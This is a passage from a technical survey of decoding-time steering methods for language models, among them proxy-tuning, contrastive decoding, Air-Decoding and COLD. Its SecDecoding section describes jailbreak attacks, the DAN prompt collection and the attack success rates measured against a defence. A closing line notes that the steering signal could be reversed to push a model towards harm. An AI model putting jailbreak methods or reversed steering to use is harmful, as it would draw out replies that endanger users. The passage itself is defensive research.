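Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen computer process. In this invented example, the untuned small model opens with a refusal 1% of the time, and its safety-tuned version does so 20% of the time because the word "kill" makes the request resemble its training examples. Tuning multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 25. If the large model also starts at 1%, proxy-tuning raises its refusal rate to 20%, or to 86% at α = 2. Direct tuning might have left the rate near 1%, since a larger model is better at telling the two senses of "kill" apart.

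*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports something like this in practice: using such arithmetic directly made a large model refuse too often. It attributes this largely to the difference in capacity between the large and small models. Its method tracks how often the expert and the combined model agree on tokens, and switches between a helpful and a safe decoding scheme accordingly.

*Proxy Policy Steering* (2026) applies the idea to policies that generate actions rather than text, and gives two conditions for it to work. The small untuned model has to match the large one on the inputs that matter for the task, and the two small models have to share errors so that subtraction removes them. Subtracting the large model instead of the small untuned one violated the second condition, and the success rate fell from 64% to 55%. The same reasoning explains why the DExperts pair had to come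 from one domain.

The method can work even when the large model is many times the size of the small ones. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, in its July 2025 version, added the difference between a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and its base version to Qwen2.5-32B, a model 21 times larger. This raised the share of maths problems solved at the first attempt by a relative 26%. Training the small model further on correct and incorrect solutions sampled from both models increased the gain to 29%. Long step-by-step reasoning may transfer well because it is partly a way of writing, and the large model already has much of the mathematical knowledge.

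### Contrastive decoding subtracts a weaker model

Contrastive decoding looks similar but has another purpose. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted better prose from an ordinary large model and had no particular attribute in mind. They noticed that small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones. A token that the large model favours much more than the small one is therefore likely to be a good choice. With $P$ for the large model and $P^-$ for the small "amateur", each candidate token gets the score

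$$\ln P(v) - \ln P^-(v)$$

The method considers only tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a tenth of the top token's. It then searches for a continuation with a high total score instead of sampling one.

The cut-off serves the same purpose as truncation in DExperts. Without it, the method's score on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.92 to 0.01. Human raters judged text generated with the cut-off more coherent than text from nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as they judged it less coherent.

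*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) gives a later version of the formula, $(1+\beta)z - \beta z^-$, which is the same as DExperts without an expert. DExperts subtracts a model trained on unwanted text, whereas contrastive decoding subtracts a less capable model. Contrastive decoding is therefore poorly suited to security, because if a large and a small code model both favour the same insecure function, subtraction does little to make that function less likely. Li and colleagues found a related limit in summarisation, where the small model's preferred outputs were already good and subtracting them lowered the score.

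### SecDecoding: a signal that varies with disagreement

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed *SecDecoding* to protect chat models against jailbreaks, not to make code secure. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training and draw out harmful replies. The researchers had found that the first words of a reply matter a great deal. When they forced Qwen2-7B to begin with "I'm", the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 85% to 19%. They also found that safety tuning raises the probability of refusal words even when the tuned model still gives an unsafe answer. The difference between the tuned and untuned models can therefore carry a signal that the tuned model's own text does not show.

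The preparation takes little data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 36 harmful requests paired with refusals and 18 harmless requests paired with the small model's own answers. Using its own answers keeps the tuned and untuned versions close together on ordinary questions. Generation then repeats three steps for every token:

1. The small base model and its safety-tuned version read the text so far, and the system subtracts their logits to get $z_t^+ - z_t^-$.
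2. The system measures how much the two models disagree about a fixed list of tokens, mostly from refusals ("sorry", "cannot") with a few from agreement ("sure"). It considers only those to which at least one of the models gives a probability above a threshold, and adds up the absolute differences: $d_t = \sum_i |P_t^+(i) - P_t^-(i)|$. This sets the control strength,

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\text{base}}\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta d_t}\big)\,e^{-\gamma(t-1)}$$

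3. The system adds $\alpha_t(z_t^+ - z_t^-)$ to the large model's logits and chooses the next token from the result.

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha_{\text{base}} = 10$, $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.05$. At the first token, a disagreement of 0.01 gives a control strength of about 0.95, and a disagreement of 0.5 gives 9.9, far above the 2 and 3.2 in the main DExperts experiments. If the disagreement stayed at 0.5, the strength would fall to 3.7 by the twenty-first token. Once it drops below one in a million, the system returns to normal decoding. Unlike in proxy-tuning, early steering is enough here, probably because the large model can already hold a conversation and will continue a refusal once it has started one.

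The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The averages cover seven attack methods. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a separate collection of jailbreak prompts found online. SafeDecoding is an earlier defence that fine-tunes the large model itself and applies a fixed control strength. Other developers had removed the safety training from every model except Qwen2-7B.

| Large model | Average, no defence | Average, SafeDecoding | Average, SecDecoding | DAN, no defence | DAN, SecDecoding |
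|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68 | 13 | 1 | 85 | 28 |
| Qwen2-72B | 88 | 79 | 8 | 93 | 40 |
| Llama3-8B | 63 | 3 | 3 | 86 | 33 |
| Llama3-70B | 90 | 71 | 12 | 97 | 44 |

The reductions are large, but the scoring favours the method. Wang and colleagues generated at most 32 tokens per reply and counted an attack as successful unless the reply contained a phrase from a list of refusals, so a reply that apologised and then complied would count as safe. Many of those phrases are also in the list that sets the control strength. The researchers found the opposite error under some of the other defences, where harmless but confused replies counted as successful attacks. The comparison with SafeDecoding is also uneven at the largest model sizes, because limited computing power kept the researchers from tuning SafeDecoding's settings extensively.

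Wang and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as minimal, and for Qwen2-7B it was. Its score went from 64.0 to 64.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 57.5 to 56.8 on TruthfulQA, the test of misleading questions. The Llama models also kept most of their MMLU scores, but their TruthfulQA scores fell from 51.9 to 43.2 at 8 billion parameters and from 66.2 to 54.4 at 70 billion. The quality of Llama3-8B's answers averaged 4.363 out of 5 without the defence. The paper reports an average of 3.795 with the defence, although the five component scores average 4.195.

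### Expert and anti-expert from a single model

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) lists the need for separately fine-tuned models as one drawback of DExperts. Trache (2026), in *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, avoided this by running one unchanged model, Llama 3.1 8B, in three branches with different contexts. The base branch receives the normal prompt. The expert branch also receives an instruction to be careful and respectful, and the anti-expert branch receives a description of an assistant that is often hostile and insulting. The system uses the DExperts formula to combine the three branches' logits, then appends the chosen token to all three contexts. A second version leaves out the expert branch.

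Trache aimed to match each user's tolerance for toxic language. He took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with user ratings, and scored each answer for six kinds of toxicity with Perspective API. He then measured the average distance between these scores and those of the answer the user had accepted. A smaller distance means a closer match, but not necessarily a less toxic answer.

Weak steering made the match worse. At α = 0.25, the distance grew by 8.65% with both branches and by 15.28% with the anti-expert alone. At α = 2.2, it shrank by 12.65% and 9.58%, respectively. MMLU accuracy at that strength was 70.22% with both branches and 68.48% with the anti-expert alone, compared with 70.60% for the unsteered model. Steering worked better with an expert than without one, as DExperts also found for sentiment.

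This evidence is thin, as Trache largely acknowledges. Results varied considerably between random samples of prompts, and no human judged the answers. The figures for fluency also conflict. The abstract gives a reduction in perplexity of less than 1%, but the results section gives 3.226 for the base model and 2.96 for the two-branch version at α = 2.2, a reduction of about 8%. The method is easy to try on another attribute because it only requires new instructions, but it is unclear whether a model prompted this way would represent "insecure code" accurately enough for the subtraction to work.

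### Vocabulary, access and running cost

Like DExperts, proxy-tuning needs models with a shared vocabulary. Liu and colleagues point out that even closed models often have public tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If the vocabularies differ, mapping tokens from one to the other can help. Wang and colleagues steered Qwen2 models with a Llama pair by turning each Llama token back into text, splitting that text with the Qwen2 tokenizer and dividing the probability among the resulting tokens. Attack success stayed between 0% and 14.17%. In rare cases the two model families tended towards different refusals, and the steering signal lowered the probability of both. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* avoids token matching by combining predictions one byte at a time. Llama 3.1 8B steered this way by a small OLMo 2 pair consistently beat both the unsteered Llama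 model and the small tuned model.

Access to a large model's probabilities can be limited. For the version of GPT-3.5 that Liu and colleagues used in 2023, OpenAI's interface returned only five log probabilities per step, compared with 100 for GPT-3 Ada. Steering could reorder those five candidates but could not promote a safe token that was missing from the list. The interface also started a new reply with every request, so the researchers could not add a chosen token and ask for the next distribution. This limited them to steering single-token answers, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news. An expert trained on relevant articles scored 37.2% alone, but steering with it raised GPT-3.5's score from 54.2% to 56.5%.

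Wang and colleagues also report near-total protection for GPT-3.5 using its top five probabilities, but the result is unreliable as printed because four of the five rows in their table repeat the Qwen2-7B figures exactly. These methods are therefore practical mainly for people who run open-weight models themselves and companies that control their own models. A customer of a closed model needs an interface that returns enough probabilities and can continue a partial reply.

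The extra models also slow generation and take up memory. When Liu and colleagues ran the three models one after another, proxy-tuning took 2.3 to 2.5 times as long as a directly tuned model at 13 billion parameters and 1.4 to 1.6 times as long at 70 billion. A pilot version that ran them in parallel was about as fast as the tuned model but used three GPUs instead of one. At two bytes per parameter, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models adds 28 gigabytes of weights. This increases the memory needed for weights by a fifth with a 70-billion-parameter base model and more than doubles it with a 13-billion-parameter one. Trache's approach stores only one set of weights but still processes up to three texts at every step.

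SecDecoding slowed Qwen2-72B from 3.7 to 2.5 tokens per second and Llama3-70B from 7.2 to 2.3. Wang and colleagues then added speculative decoding, in which the small expert drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, and the speeds rose to 5.6 and 7.2. The undefended models appear to have run without speculative decoding, which would have made them faster too, so the reported speed-up of 1.5 times does not show how much steering slows a model.

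Anyone who can add the difference between two models can also reverse its sign and steer towards harm, as the DExperts authors warned.

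## Air-Decoding: rebalancing attribute weights to keep text fluent

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts only up to α = 3.4. Zhong and colleagues studied stronger control and found that fluency drops sharply once its strength passes a critical value. They called this drop attribute collapse and designed Air-Decoding to prevent it. The method compresses the probabilities that GPT-2 gives with each of its two learned prefixes before comparing them.

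### A class probability in place of a ratio

Write $x_{<t}$ for the text so far, $x_t$ for a candidate token, $x_{1:t}$ for the text with that token added, and $a$ for the wanted attribute. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = \frac{P(a \mid x_{1:t})\,P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Adding the control strength ω as an exponent gives the decoding rule:

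$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;P(a \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

The first factor is the base model's probability, and the second is the chance that the text has the attribute if it continues with this token. At ω = 1 this is Bayes' rule. Raising ω above 1 is a heuristic for stronger control.

An ordinary classifier would have to read the text once for every token in the vocabulary to supply the second factor. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided this with a language model that can be conditioned on either class. Let $P^+$ and $P^-$ be its probabilities under the wanted and the unwanted class. If both classes are equally likely beforehand, then

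$$P(a \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\prod_{j} P^+(x_j \mid x_{<j})}{\prod_{j} P^+(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \prod_{j} P^-(x_j \mid x_{<j})}$$

Only the last term of each product depends on the candidate token, so two passes of the model are enough to score the entire vocabulary. Krause and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10,000 times less computation than a classifier that reads each candidate in turn. When they steered GPT-2 XL with a fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without steering.

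GeDi also raises each product to the power of a learned constant divided by t, so that long texts do not push the class probability to 0 or 1. Its training loss rewards correct classification as well as good prediction of the next token, and it filters out candidates with a low class probability. Air-Decoding keeps the basic formula without these three additions and replaces the fine-tuned model with the two prefixes.

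At the first generated token, this formula gives the weight $r/(1+r)$, where $r = P^+/P^-$. This weight is bounded, while the DExperts weight, $r^\alpha$, is not. A neutral token with r = 1 gets 0.5. Even at ω = 140, a token with r = 1,000 gains only 3.5 times as much as one with r = 100. Under DExperts, it gains 251 times as much at α = 2.4, the setting Zhong and colleagues used for that method.

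However, a limit on each weight does not limit the ratio between two weights. At ω = 140, a token with r = 100 gains a factor of about $10^{41}$ over a neutral one. The rule gives strongly positive words nearly equal weights but gives far smaller weights to neutral words, which include most of the words that hold a sentence together.

### Attribute collapse

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the problem with samples from GeDi and DExperts. A positive GeDi sample mixes pleasant words such as "flourished" and "shone" with fragments of other words. A negative DExperts sample starts as a book review and then repeats variations on "waste of time". A classifier would probably label both correctly, so accuracy stays high even when the text becomes useless. The researchers blame the weights, which are much larger for attribute words such as "good" than for words without sentiment.

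Zhong and colleagues say they are the first to identify the phenomenon, but others had already described the underlying trade-off. *What makes a good conversation?* (2019) warned that weighted decoding can produce text outside the normal range when the weight is too high. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, reported that stronger control makes incoherent and repetitive text more likely. They attributed this to steering at the wrong positions and added a small regulator that adjusts the signal at each position. Zhong and colleagues contribute the name, the idea of a critical value and a diagnosis based on the balance between words.

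Several later methods vary the control strength from token to token. *RSA-Control* (2024) sets it between a minimum and a maximum by comparing controlled with uncontrolled decoding, both for consistency with the input and for how recognisable the attribute is. *ECO Decoding* (2025) calculates it from two entropies, which measure how evenly the base model spreads probability over tokens and how evenly a classifier spreads it over attributes. Air-Decoding keeps the control strength, ω, fixed and changes the attribute weights instead.

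### The reconstruction step

Before calculating the class probability, Air-Decoding replaces every probability from the two prefixed models with

$$\tilde{P} = -\frac{1}{\ln P}$$

Zhong and colleagues call this attribute distribution reconstruction, although the new values no longer sum to 1. Their example is the first token after the prompt "The painting", with positive sentiment as the target.

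| | "good" | "of" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with positive prefix | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Probability with negative prefix | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Class probability before reconstruction | 0.909 | 0.375 |
| Reconstructed value, positive prefix | 0.434 | 0.285 |
| Reconstructed value, negative prefix | 0.217 | 0.334 |
| Class probability after reconstruction | 0.667 | 0.460 |

"The painting good" is ungrammatical, so a large weight on "good" is a mistake. Reconstruction narrows the gap between the weights on "good" and "of", but the method still raises those weights to the power ω. At ω = 5, reconstruction reduces the preference for "good" over "of" from 84-fold to 6.3-fold, a preference the base model could easily override. At ω = 140, the paper's setting for sentiment, the preference falls from about $7 \times 10^{53}$ to $3 \times 10^{22}$, and either would outweigh almost any difference in the base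 model's probabilities.

For these two words, reconstruction at ω = 140 has the same effect as lowering ω to 58 without it. The example therefore fails to explain why reconstruction should work better than weaker control. A more promising explanation comes from rewriting the formula. If $L^+ = -\ln P^+$ and $L^- = -\ln P^-$, the class probability after reconstruction is

$$\frac{1/L^+}{1/L^+ + 1/L^-} = \frac{L^-}{L^+ + L^-}$$

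Reconstruction makes the class probability depend on the ratio between $L^-$ and $L^+$ instead of their difference, so how likely the token is in context also matters. Suppose two tokens are each ten times as likely with the positive prefix as with the negative one. The first has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, the second 0.001 and 0.0001. Before reconstruction, both have a class probability of 0.909. Afterwards the first has 0.667 and the second 0.571, which at ω = 140 gives the first a two-billion-fold advantage. Among words that fit the attribute, reconstruction thus favours those to which the prefixed models assign higher probabilities, an effect that lowering ω would not produce.

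The same property reduces the weight of noise. In the DExperts example, `Tuesday` had probabilities of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-10}$ after `hashlib.`, and was excluded only because DExperts truncates the base model's list first. Air-Decoding applies top-k sampling only after combining the probabilities. Without reconstruction, such a token gets a class probability of 0.9999, higher than "good" in the painting example. With reconstruction, it gets 0.625, lower than "good". The paper states that reconstruction preserves the order of the elements, which is true within each distribution, but the order of the final class probabilities can change.

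Reconstruction can also widen the gap between two tokens' attribute weights. Zhong and colleagues describe it as compressing the values into a small range, but this is true only of low probabilities, since 0.99 becomes 99.5. Suppose a token is almost forced, with a probability of 0.9 under the positive prefix and 0.99 under the negative one. Reconstruction lowers its class probability from 0.476 to 0.087. An alternative token with the remaining 0.1 and 0.01 gets 0.667, so its advantage grows from 1.9-fold to 7.7-fold before the exponent is applied. Nearly forced tokens are common, for instance in the second half of a long word or in the syntax of program code.

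### How earlier tokens weaken or strengthen the control

The products in the class probability run over all the tokens generated so far. Appendix A.2 of the paper collects the earlier ones in a single number:

$$P(a \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\tilde{P}^+(x_t)}{\tilde{P}^+(x_t) + \delta_t\,\tilde{P}^-(x_t)}, \qquad \delta_t = \prod_{j<t} \frac{\tilde{P}^-(x_j)}{\tilde{P}^+(x_j)}$$

At the first generated token, δ is 1. Each token that leans towards the attribute lowers δ. As δ approaches 0, the class probability approaches 1 for every candidate and the steering stops. Tokens that lean away from the attribute raise δ and strengthen the steering again.

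This has a large effect at ω = 140. Every token like "good" in the painting example halves δ. If later steps offered the same choice with the same probabilities, the preference for "good" over "of" would be about 17-fold after five such tokens and 2-fold after seven. The control starts out very strong and becomes mild once the text is clearly positive, which helps explain how the output can stay readable at such a high setting.

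It does not explain the benefit of reconstruction. Without reconstruction, each "good" reduces δ to a tenth, and the preference falls to about 1.2-fold after three, so in this example the steering would fade sooner in the version that collapses. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not investigated in depth why reconstruction prevents collapse. The preference for likely words is consistent with their results, but they did not test it separately.

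### Results against DExperts and other methods

For sentiment, Zhong and colleagues trained each prefix on 5,000 film reviews. A prefix consisted of 20 trainable positions in front of GPT-2 Medium. For each of 15 prompts, they generated 50 positive and 50 negative continuations, all 50 tokens long. Three annotators rated 100 texts per task from 1 to 5 for relevance to the attribute, fluency and fit with the prompt. Every method in the table steered GPT-2 Medium, except in the two rows marked "Large". Contrastive prefixes are trained together for opposing attributes.

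| Method | Accuracy, % | Perplexity | Dist-3 | Human relevance | Human fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning | 62.15 | 38.49 | 0.82 | 2.28 | 3.52 |
| PPLM | 69.06 | 34.89 | 0.77 | 2.54 | 3.56 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 75.66 | 35.32 | 0.81 | 2.77 | 3.63 |
| GeDi | 94.23 | 169.86 | 0.74 | 3.38 | 2.60 |
| DExperts | 94.74 | 51.99 | 0.85 | 3.51 | 3.02 |
| DisCup, Large | 95.20 | 39.14 | 0.80 | 3.85 | 3.47 |
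| Air-Decoding | 96.82 | 26.66 | 0.78 | 4.03 | 3.96 |
| Air-Decoding, Large | 96.16 | 18.59 | 0.76 | 3.93 | 4.01 |

Air-Decoding is slightly more accurate than DExperts, by about 31 texts out of 1,500. Its advantage in fluency is much larger, with roughly half the perplexity and higher ratings from annotators. The comparison omits unsteered GPT-2, so the table does not show how much Air-Decoding reduces fluency.

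The settings may have put the older methods at a disadvantage. All the methods on GPT-2 Medium sampled from the top 200 tokens, whereas Liu and colleagues had used nucleus sampling at 0.9 for DExperts. GeDi ran at ω = 160 with random sampling, whereas Krause and colleagues had used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty. Some of the GeDi topic samples end in a long row of exclamation marks. This could be a numerical fault rather than a failure of the method, since the exclamation mark is the first entry in GPT-2's vocabulary.

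Some of the drop in perplexity with the larger base model may also come from the measurement, because GPT-2 Large both wrote the text and scored it. More generally, common words lower perplexity, which SLOR, another fluency score, corrects for. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026), one system ranked fourth of nine entries on perplexity but eighth on SLOR when several attributes were controlled at once. Air-Decoding appears to favour likely words, so a similar correction would be useful, and the human ratings are important support for its fluency.

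For topic control, Zhong and colleagues trained four prefixes, one each on news about world affairs, sports, business and science. The class-probability formula extends to four topics by adding a term to its denominator for each extra class. Air-Decoding reached 97.21% accuracy at a perplexity of 31.18, compared with 94.27% at 104.46 for GeDi. Zhong and colleagues left out DExperts because it cannot handle more than two classes.

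The results for detoxification were less clear-cut. The test used 203 prompts from the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, excluding very toxic prompts. DisCup had the lowest average toxicity, 14.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 18.5 for Air-Decoding and 20.0 for DExperts. Air-Decoding had the lowest perplexity of the three, 48.29, against 58.06 for DExperts and 63.90 for DisCup. Human raters likewise scored DisCup slightly higher on relevance and Air-Decoding higher on fluency.

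The comparison with DExperts is doubtful because Zhong and colleagues ran DExperts at α = 0.9, less than half the α = 2 that Liu and colleagues chose for detoxification. Air-Decoding's 1.5-point lead could disappear at the higher setting, although DExperts would probably lose more fluency too. The comparison with GeDi, PPLM and contrastive prefixes is even less certain, because their figures came from an earlier paper and Perspective API, which supplied the toxicity scores, has changed over time.

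Using GPT-2 Large as the base model made the text more fluent in all three tasks but weakened control, and toxicity rose from 18.5 to 21.6. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the larger model needed more training data than the 5,000 examples used per attribute.

### Removing the reconstruction and shrinking the training set

The main evidence for reconstruction comes from comparing results with and without it as control strength increases. For sentiment, both versions became very accurate, but perplexity stayed stable only with reconstruction. For topics, the loss of fluency without it was milder, which Zhong and colleagues tentatively attribute to more balanced training data. For detoxification, reconstruction improved fluency but weakened control, leaving the text more toxic than it was without reconstruction.

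The researchers then compared the 200 most probable tokens at each step in the base model's distribution, the attribute weights and the combined output. At high strength with reconstruction, about 20 of the output's top 200 tokens (10%) also appeared in both other lists, compared with two (1%) without it. These shared tokens suit both the context and the attribute.

This result makes collapse easier to understand, because with only two suitable candidates, sampling will often produce a token that suits the attribute but not the sentence. But the measurement counts tokens without regard to their probability, so it does not show how often the system chose one of those 20. It also shows what reconstruction changes, but not the cause.

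Stronger control still reduced diversity. As ω rose from 10 to 140, Dist-1 fell from 0.144 to 0.132, Dist-2 from 0.608 to 0.551 and Dist-3 from 0.844 to 0.785. Zhong and colleagues explain that stronger control concentrates the attribute weights on high-probability tokens. So part of the low perplexity in the main results may come from more predictable wording.

The collapse returned when prefixes were trained on fewer than 500 reviews each, with perplexity rising as ω increased even with reconstruction on. Perplexity remained stable with more than 1,000 reviews, and accuracy hardly improved beyond 5,000. For topics, 1,000 examples were enough for 90% accuracy. The researchers suspect that a poorly trained prefix has learned too little about the attribute, leaving few tokens that satisfy both it and the base model. Anyone applying Air-Decoding to a new attribute therefore needs to check fluency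 at several control strengths, especially when labelled examples are scarce.

### Control over longer texts

The original experiments stopped at 50 tokens. In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran Air-Decoding on GPT-2 Medium at lengths from 64 to 512 tokens. At 64 tokens, their results were close to the original ones, with 96.07% accuracy for sentiment and 96.23% for topics. These results are good support for the method, but they aren't fully independent because the team reused the original classifiers and topic prefixes.

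Control then weakened as the texts got longer. At 512 tokens, accuracy was 89.07% for sentiment and 81.18% for topics. When Yang and colleagues split the 512-token sentiment texts in two, 92.47% of the first halves had the right sentiment, but only 74.93% of the second halves did.

They attribute the decline to attention dilution. A model divides a fixed total of attention among all the positions it reads. If the split were even, a 20-position prefix would receive 20% of the attention in a 100-position text and 4% in a 500-position one. Measured attention to the prefix fell roughly along this curve.

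The history factor δ could also contribute, because it reduces the steering once a text has accumulated enough evidence of the attribute. Topic accuracy with plain prefix-tuning barely changed, from 70.83% at 64 tokens to 70.33% at 512, although its prefix should suffer from dilution too. But contrastive prefixes, which have no history factor, fell from 88.68% to 69.15%. The experiments do not show how much each cause contributes.

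To counter dilution, Yang and colleagues increase the attention scores of the prefix as the text grows, and for Air-Decoding they do the same for the prompt in the base model. At 512 tokens, this raised sentiment accuracy from 89.07% to 94.27%, but it also raised perplexity from 21.74 to 33.67. They call such increases moderate, although this one is over 50%. At 256 tokens, boosting the prefix alone raised accuracy from 94.00% to 95.40% with no loss of fluency. Boosting the prompt as well raised accuracy to 98.07% and caused all of the increase in perplexity. The result only modestly supports dilution as the main problem, since most of the gain came from a change that does not involve the prefix.

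They also replaced the trained prefixes with written ones in their sentiment tests. "Very positive:" and "Very negative:" worked about as well at 64 tokens as the original prefixes did at 50 tokens after training on 5,000 reviews each. Written prefixes would remove the need for training data, but accuracy depends on their wording. At 256 tokens, it was 94.00% with "Very positive:", 86.47% with "Positive:" and 78.47% with "A positive text:".

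## COLD: sampling a whole text from an energy function

COLD (Constrained Decoding with Langevin Dynamics) drafts every position of a passage at once and revises them all together over many small steps, whereas DExperts and Air-Decoding choose each token before computing the next. Qin and colleagues presented COLD at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, using the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL as the base model. Their results are a poor guide to how the method would perform on current models.

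### Why left-to-right decoding struggles with later text

Suppose that only three words can fill the gap in "The ___ has eight legs", with these invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability after "The" | Probability that "has eight legs" follows | Product | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dog` | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 9.72 |
| `car` | 0.3 | 0.00001 | 0.000003 | 12.72 |
| `spider` | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

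A left-to-right decoder uses only the first column of probabilities, so it writes `dog` six times in ten. The products also reflect the rest of the sentence, and `spider` accounts for 94% of their total.

Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, point out that many constraints apply to the whole output and are hard to judge from an unfinished one. A decoder could in principle calculate how likely each candidate token is to lead to a good text, but the exact next-token probabilities are ratios of sums over all possible texts, as Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) explain in *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text*. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ ways to fill a gap of ten tokens.

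### Turning constraints into an energy

In COLD, each constraint is a function $f_i(y)$ that gives higher values to texts that satisfy it better, and $\lambda_i \ge 0$ is its weight. The energy and the resulting probability of a text are

$$E(y) = -\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(y), \qquad p(y) = \frac{e^{-E(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E}$ over all possible texts. Lowering the energy by 1 makes a text e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely. The energies in the table come from two constraints with a weight of 1 each, the logarithms of the two probabilities. `spider` has an energy 2.81 lower than `dog`, which makes it about 17 times as likely.

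Qin and colleagues include a minus sign in their general definition of the energy but omit it from the energy formulas for all three of their experiments. Taken literally, those formulas would steer COLD towards the least fluent text with the fewest keywords. This is presumably a slip in notation, but anyone who implements COLD from those formulas has to put the sign back.

### Soft sequences and Langevin dynamics

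Nobody can compute $Z$ for a realistic text, but the gradient of the energy does not depend on $Z$. The gradient shows how a small change to the text would raise or lower the energy. Tokens are discrete, however, so a token such as `dog` cannot be changed slightly.

COLD therefore represents a text of $T$ tokens as a soft sequence $\tilde{y} = (\tilde{y}_1, \dots, \tilde{y}_T)$, where each $\tilde{y}_t$ contains one logit for every token in the vocabulary. At each position, the base model receives as input the average of all token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), weighted by the position's softmax probabilities. If `dog` and `spider` each have probability 0.5, the input is the midpoint between their embeddings.

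The Langevin update then changes every logit a little:

$$\tilde{y}^{(n+1)} = \tilde{y}^{(n)} - \eta\, \nabla E\big(\tilde{y}^{(n)}\big) + \epsilon^{(n)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon^{(n)}$ is random noise from a normal distribution. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the method in physical terms, as a particle moving over an energy landscape. The gradient moves the particle downhill, while the noise can knock it out of a shallow hollow and also makes different runs produce different texts. The same textbook warns that Langevin sampling has serious limitations in high-dimensional spaces, and with GPT-2's vocabulary, a soft sequence of only ten tokens has 502,570 dimensions.

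The amount of noise determines whether the procedure samples or merely optimises. *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025), which applies the same update to a model's internal reasoning states, gives the standard noise level as $\sqrt{2\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. At COLD's step size of 0.1, this is 0.45. Qin and colleagues instead typically lowered the noise setting σ in stages, from 1 at the start to 0.5 at step 50, 0.1 at step 500, 0.05 at step 1,000 and 0.01 at step 1,500. The noise is therefore below the standard level for the last three quarters of a 2,000-step run, and COLD increasingly resembles plain gradient descent. Qin and colleagues describe this as a transition from exploration to optimisation, but Du and colleagues show that COLD's samples do not follow the intended distribution.

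### The algorithm from start to finish

1. The base model writes $T$ tokens by greedy decoding, and its logits become the first soft sequence. In preliminary tests, the choice of starting point had little effect on the results.
2. The system computes the energy of the soft sequence from all the constraints.
3. It calculates the gradient for every position, takes one step and adds noise. It then returns to the previous step until it has completed the chosen number of updates.
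4. It converts the soft sequence into tokens from left to right. At each position, the base model reads the tokens chosen so far and lists its $k$ most probable next tokens, $V_t^k$. The system picks the one with the highest soft logit:

$$y_t = \arg\max_{v \in V_t^k} \tilde{y}_t(v)$$

5. If the text stops in mid-sentence, the base model completes it by greedy decoding.
6. The system produces several samples this way and keeps the best, for example the one with the lowest perplexity.

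Qin and colleagues restrict the choice to the top k tokens because taking the highest soft logit from the whole vocabulary can give awkward text when constraints compete. DExperts truncates for the same purpose, but at the start of each step, whereas COLD does so after sampling. The restriction is severe, with k = 2 in the first experiment and k = 5 in the other two. With k = 2, a ten-token output has at most 1,024 possible texts. When a task requires certain keywords, COLD adds them to the candidates. Much of the output's fluency probably comes from the top-k filter and not from the energy.

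### The fluency constraint, with one update worked out

The fluency constraint compares the distribution at each position with the base model's prediction for that position:

$$f_{\text{LM}}(\tilde{y}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} P(v \mid \tilde{y}_{<t})\, \ln \text{softmax}(\tilde{y}_t)_v$$

For a single position, write $p$ for the base model's probabilities and $y$ for the soft logits. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the formula becomes $\sum_v p_v y_v - \ln \sum_u e^{y_u}$. Its derivative with respect to $y_v$ is

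$$p_v - \text{softmax}(y)_v$$

Each logit therefore rises if the soft sequence gives the token less probability than the base model does, and falls if it gives more. Suppose earlier steps have made `spider` more likely in the gap before "has eight legs". This table shows the next update, with a weight of 1, a step size of 0.1 and invented noise.

| | `dog` | `car` | `spider` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's probability, p | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
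| Soft logit, y | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| softmax(y) | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |
| Gradient, p − softmax(y) | 0.388 | 0.088 | −0.476 |
| Logit after the gradient step | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.952 |
| Noise | 0.400 | −0.600 | 0.100 |
| New logit | 0.439 | −0.591 | 1.052 |
| New softmax | 0.312 | 0.111 | 0.577 |

Without noise, the probability of `spider` would fall only from 0.576 to 0.559. The noise cancels this change, but the noise varies at random from step to step, while the gradient keeps pushing in the same direction. In the first experiment the fluency constraint had a weight of 0.3, which made each step less than a third as large as the one here. COLD therefore needs many steps.

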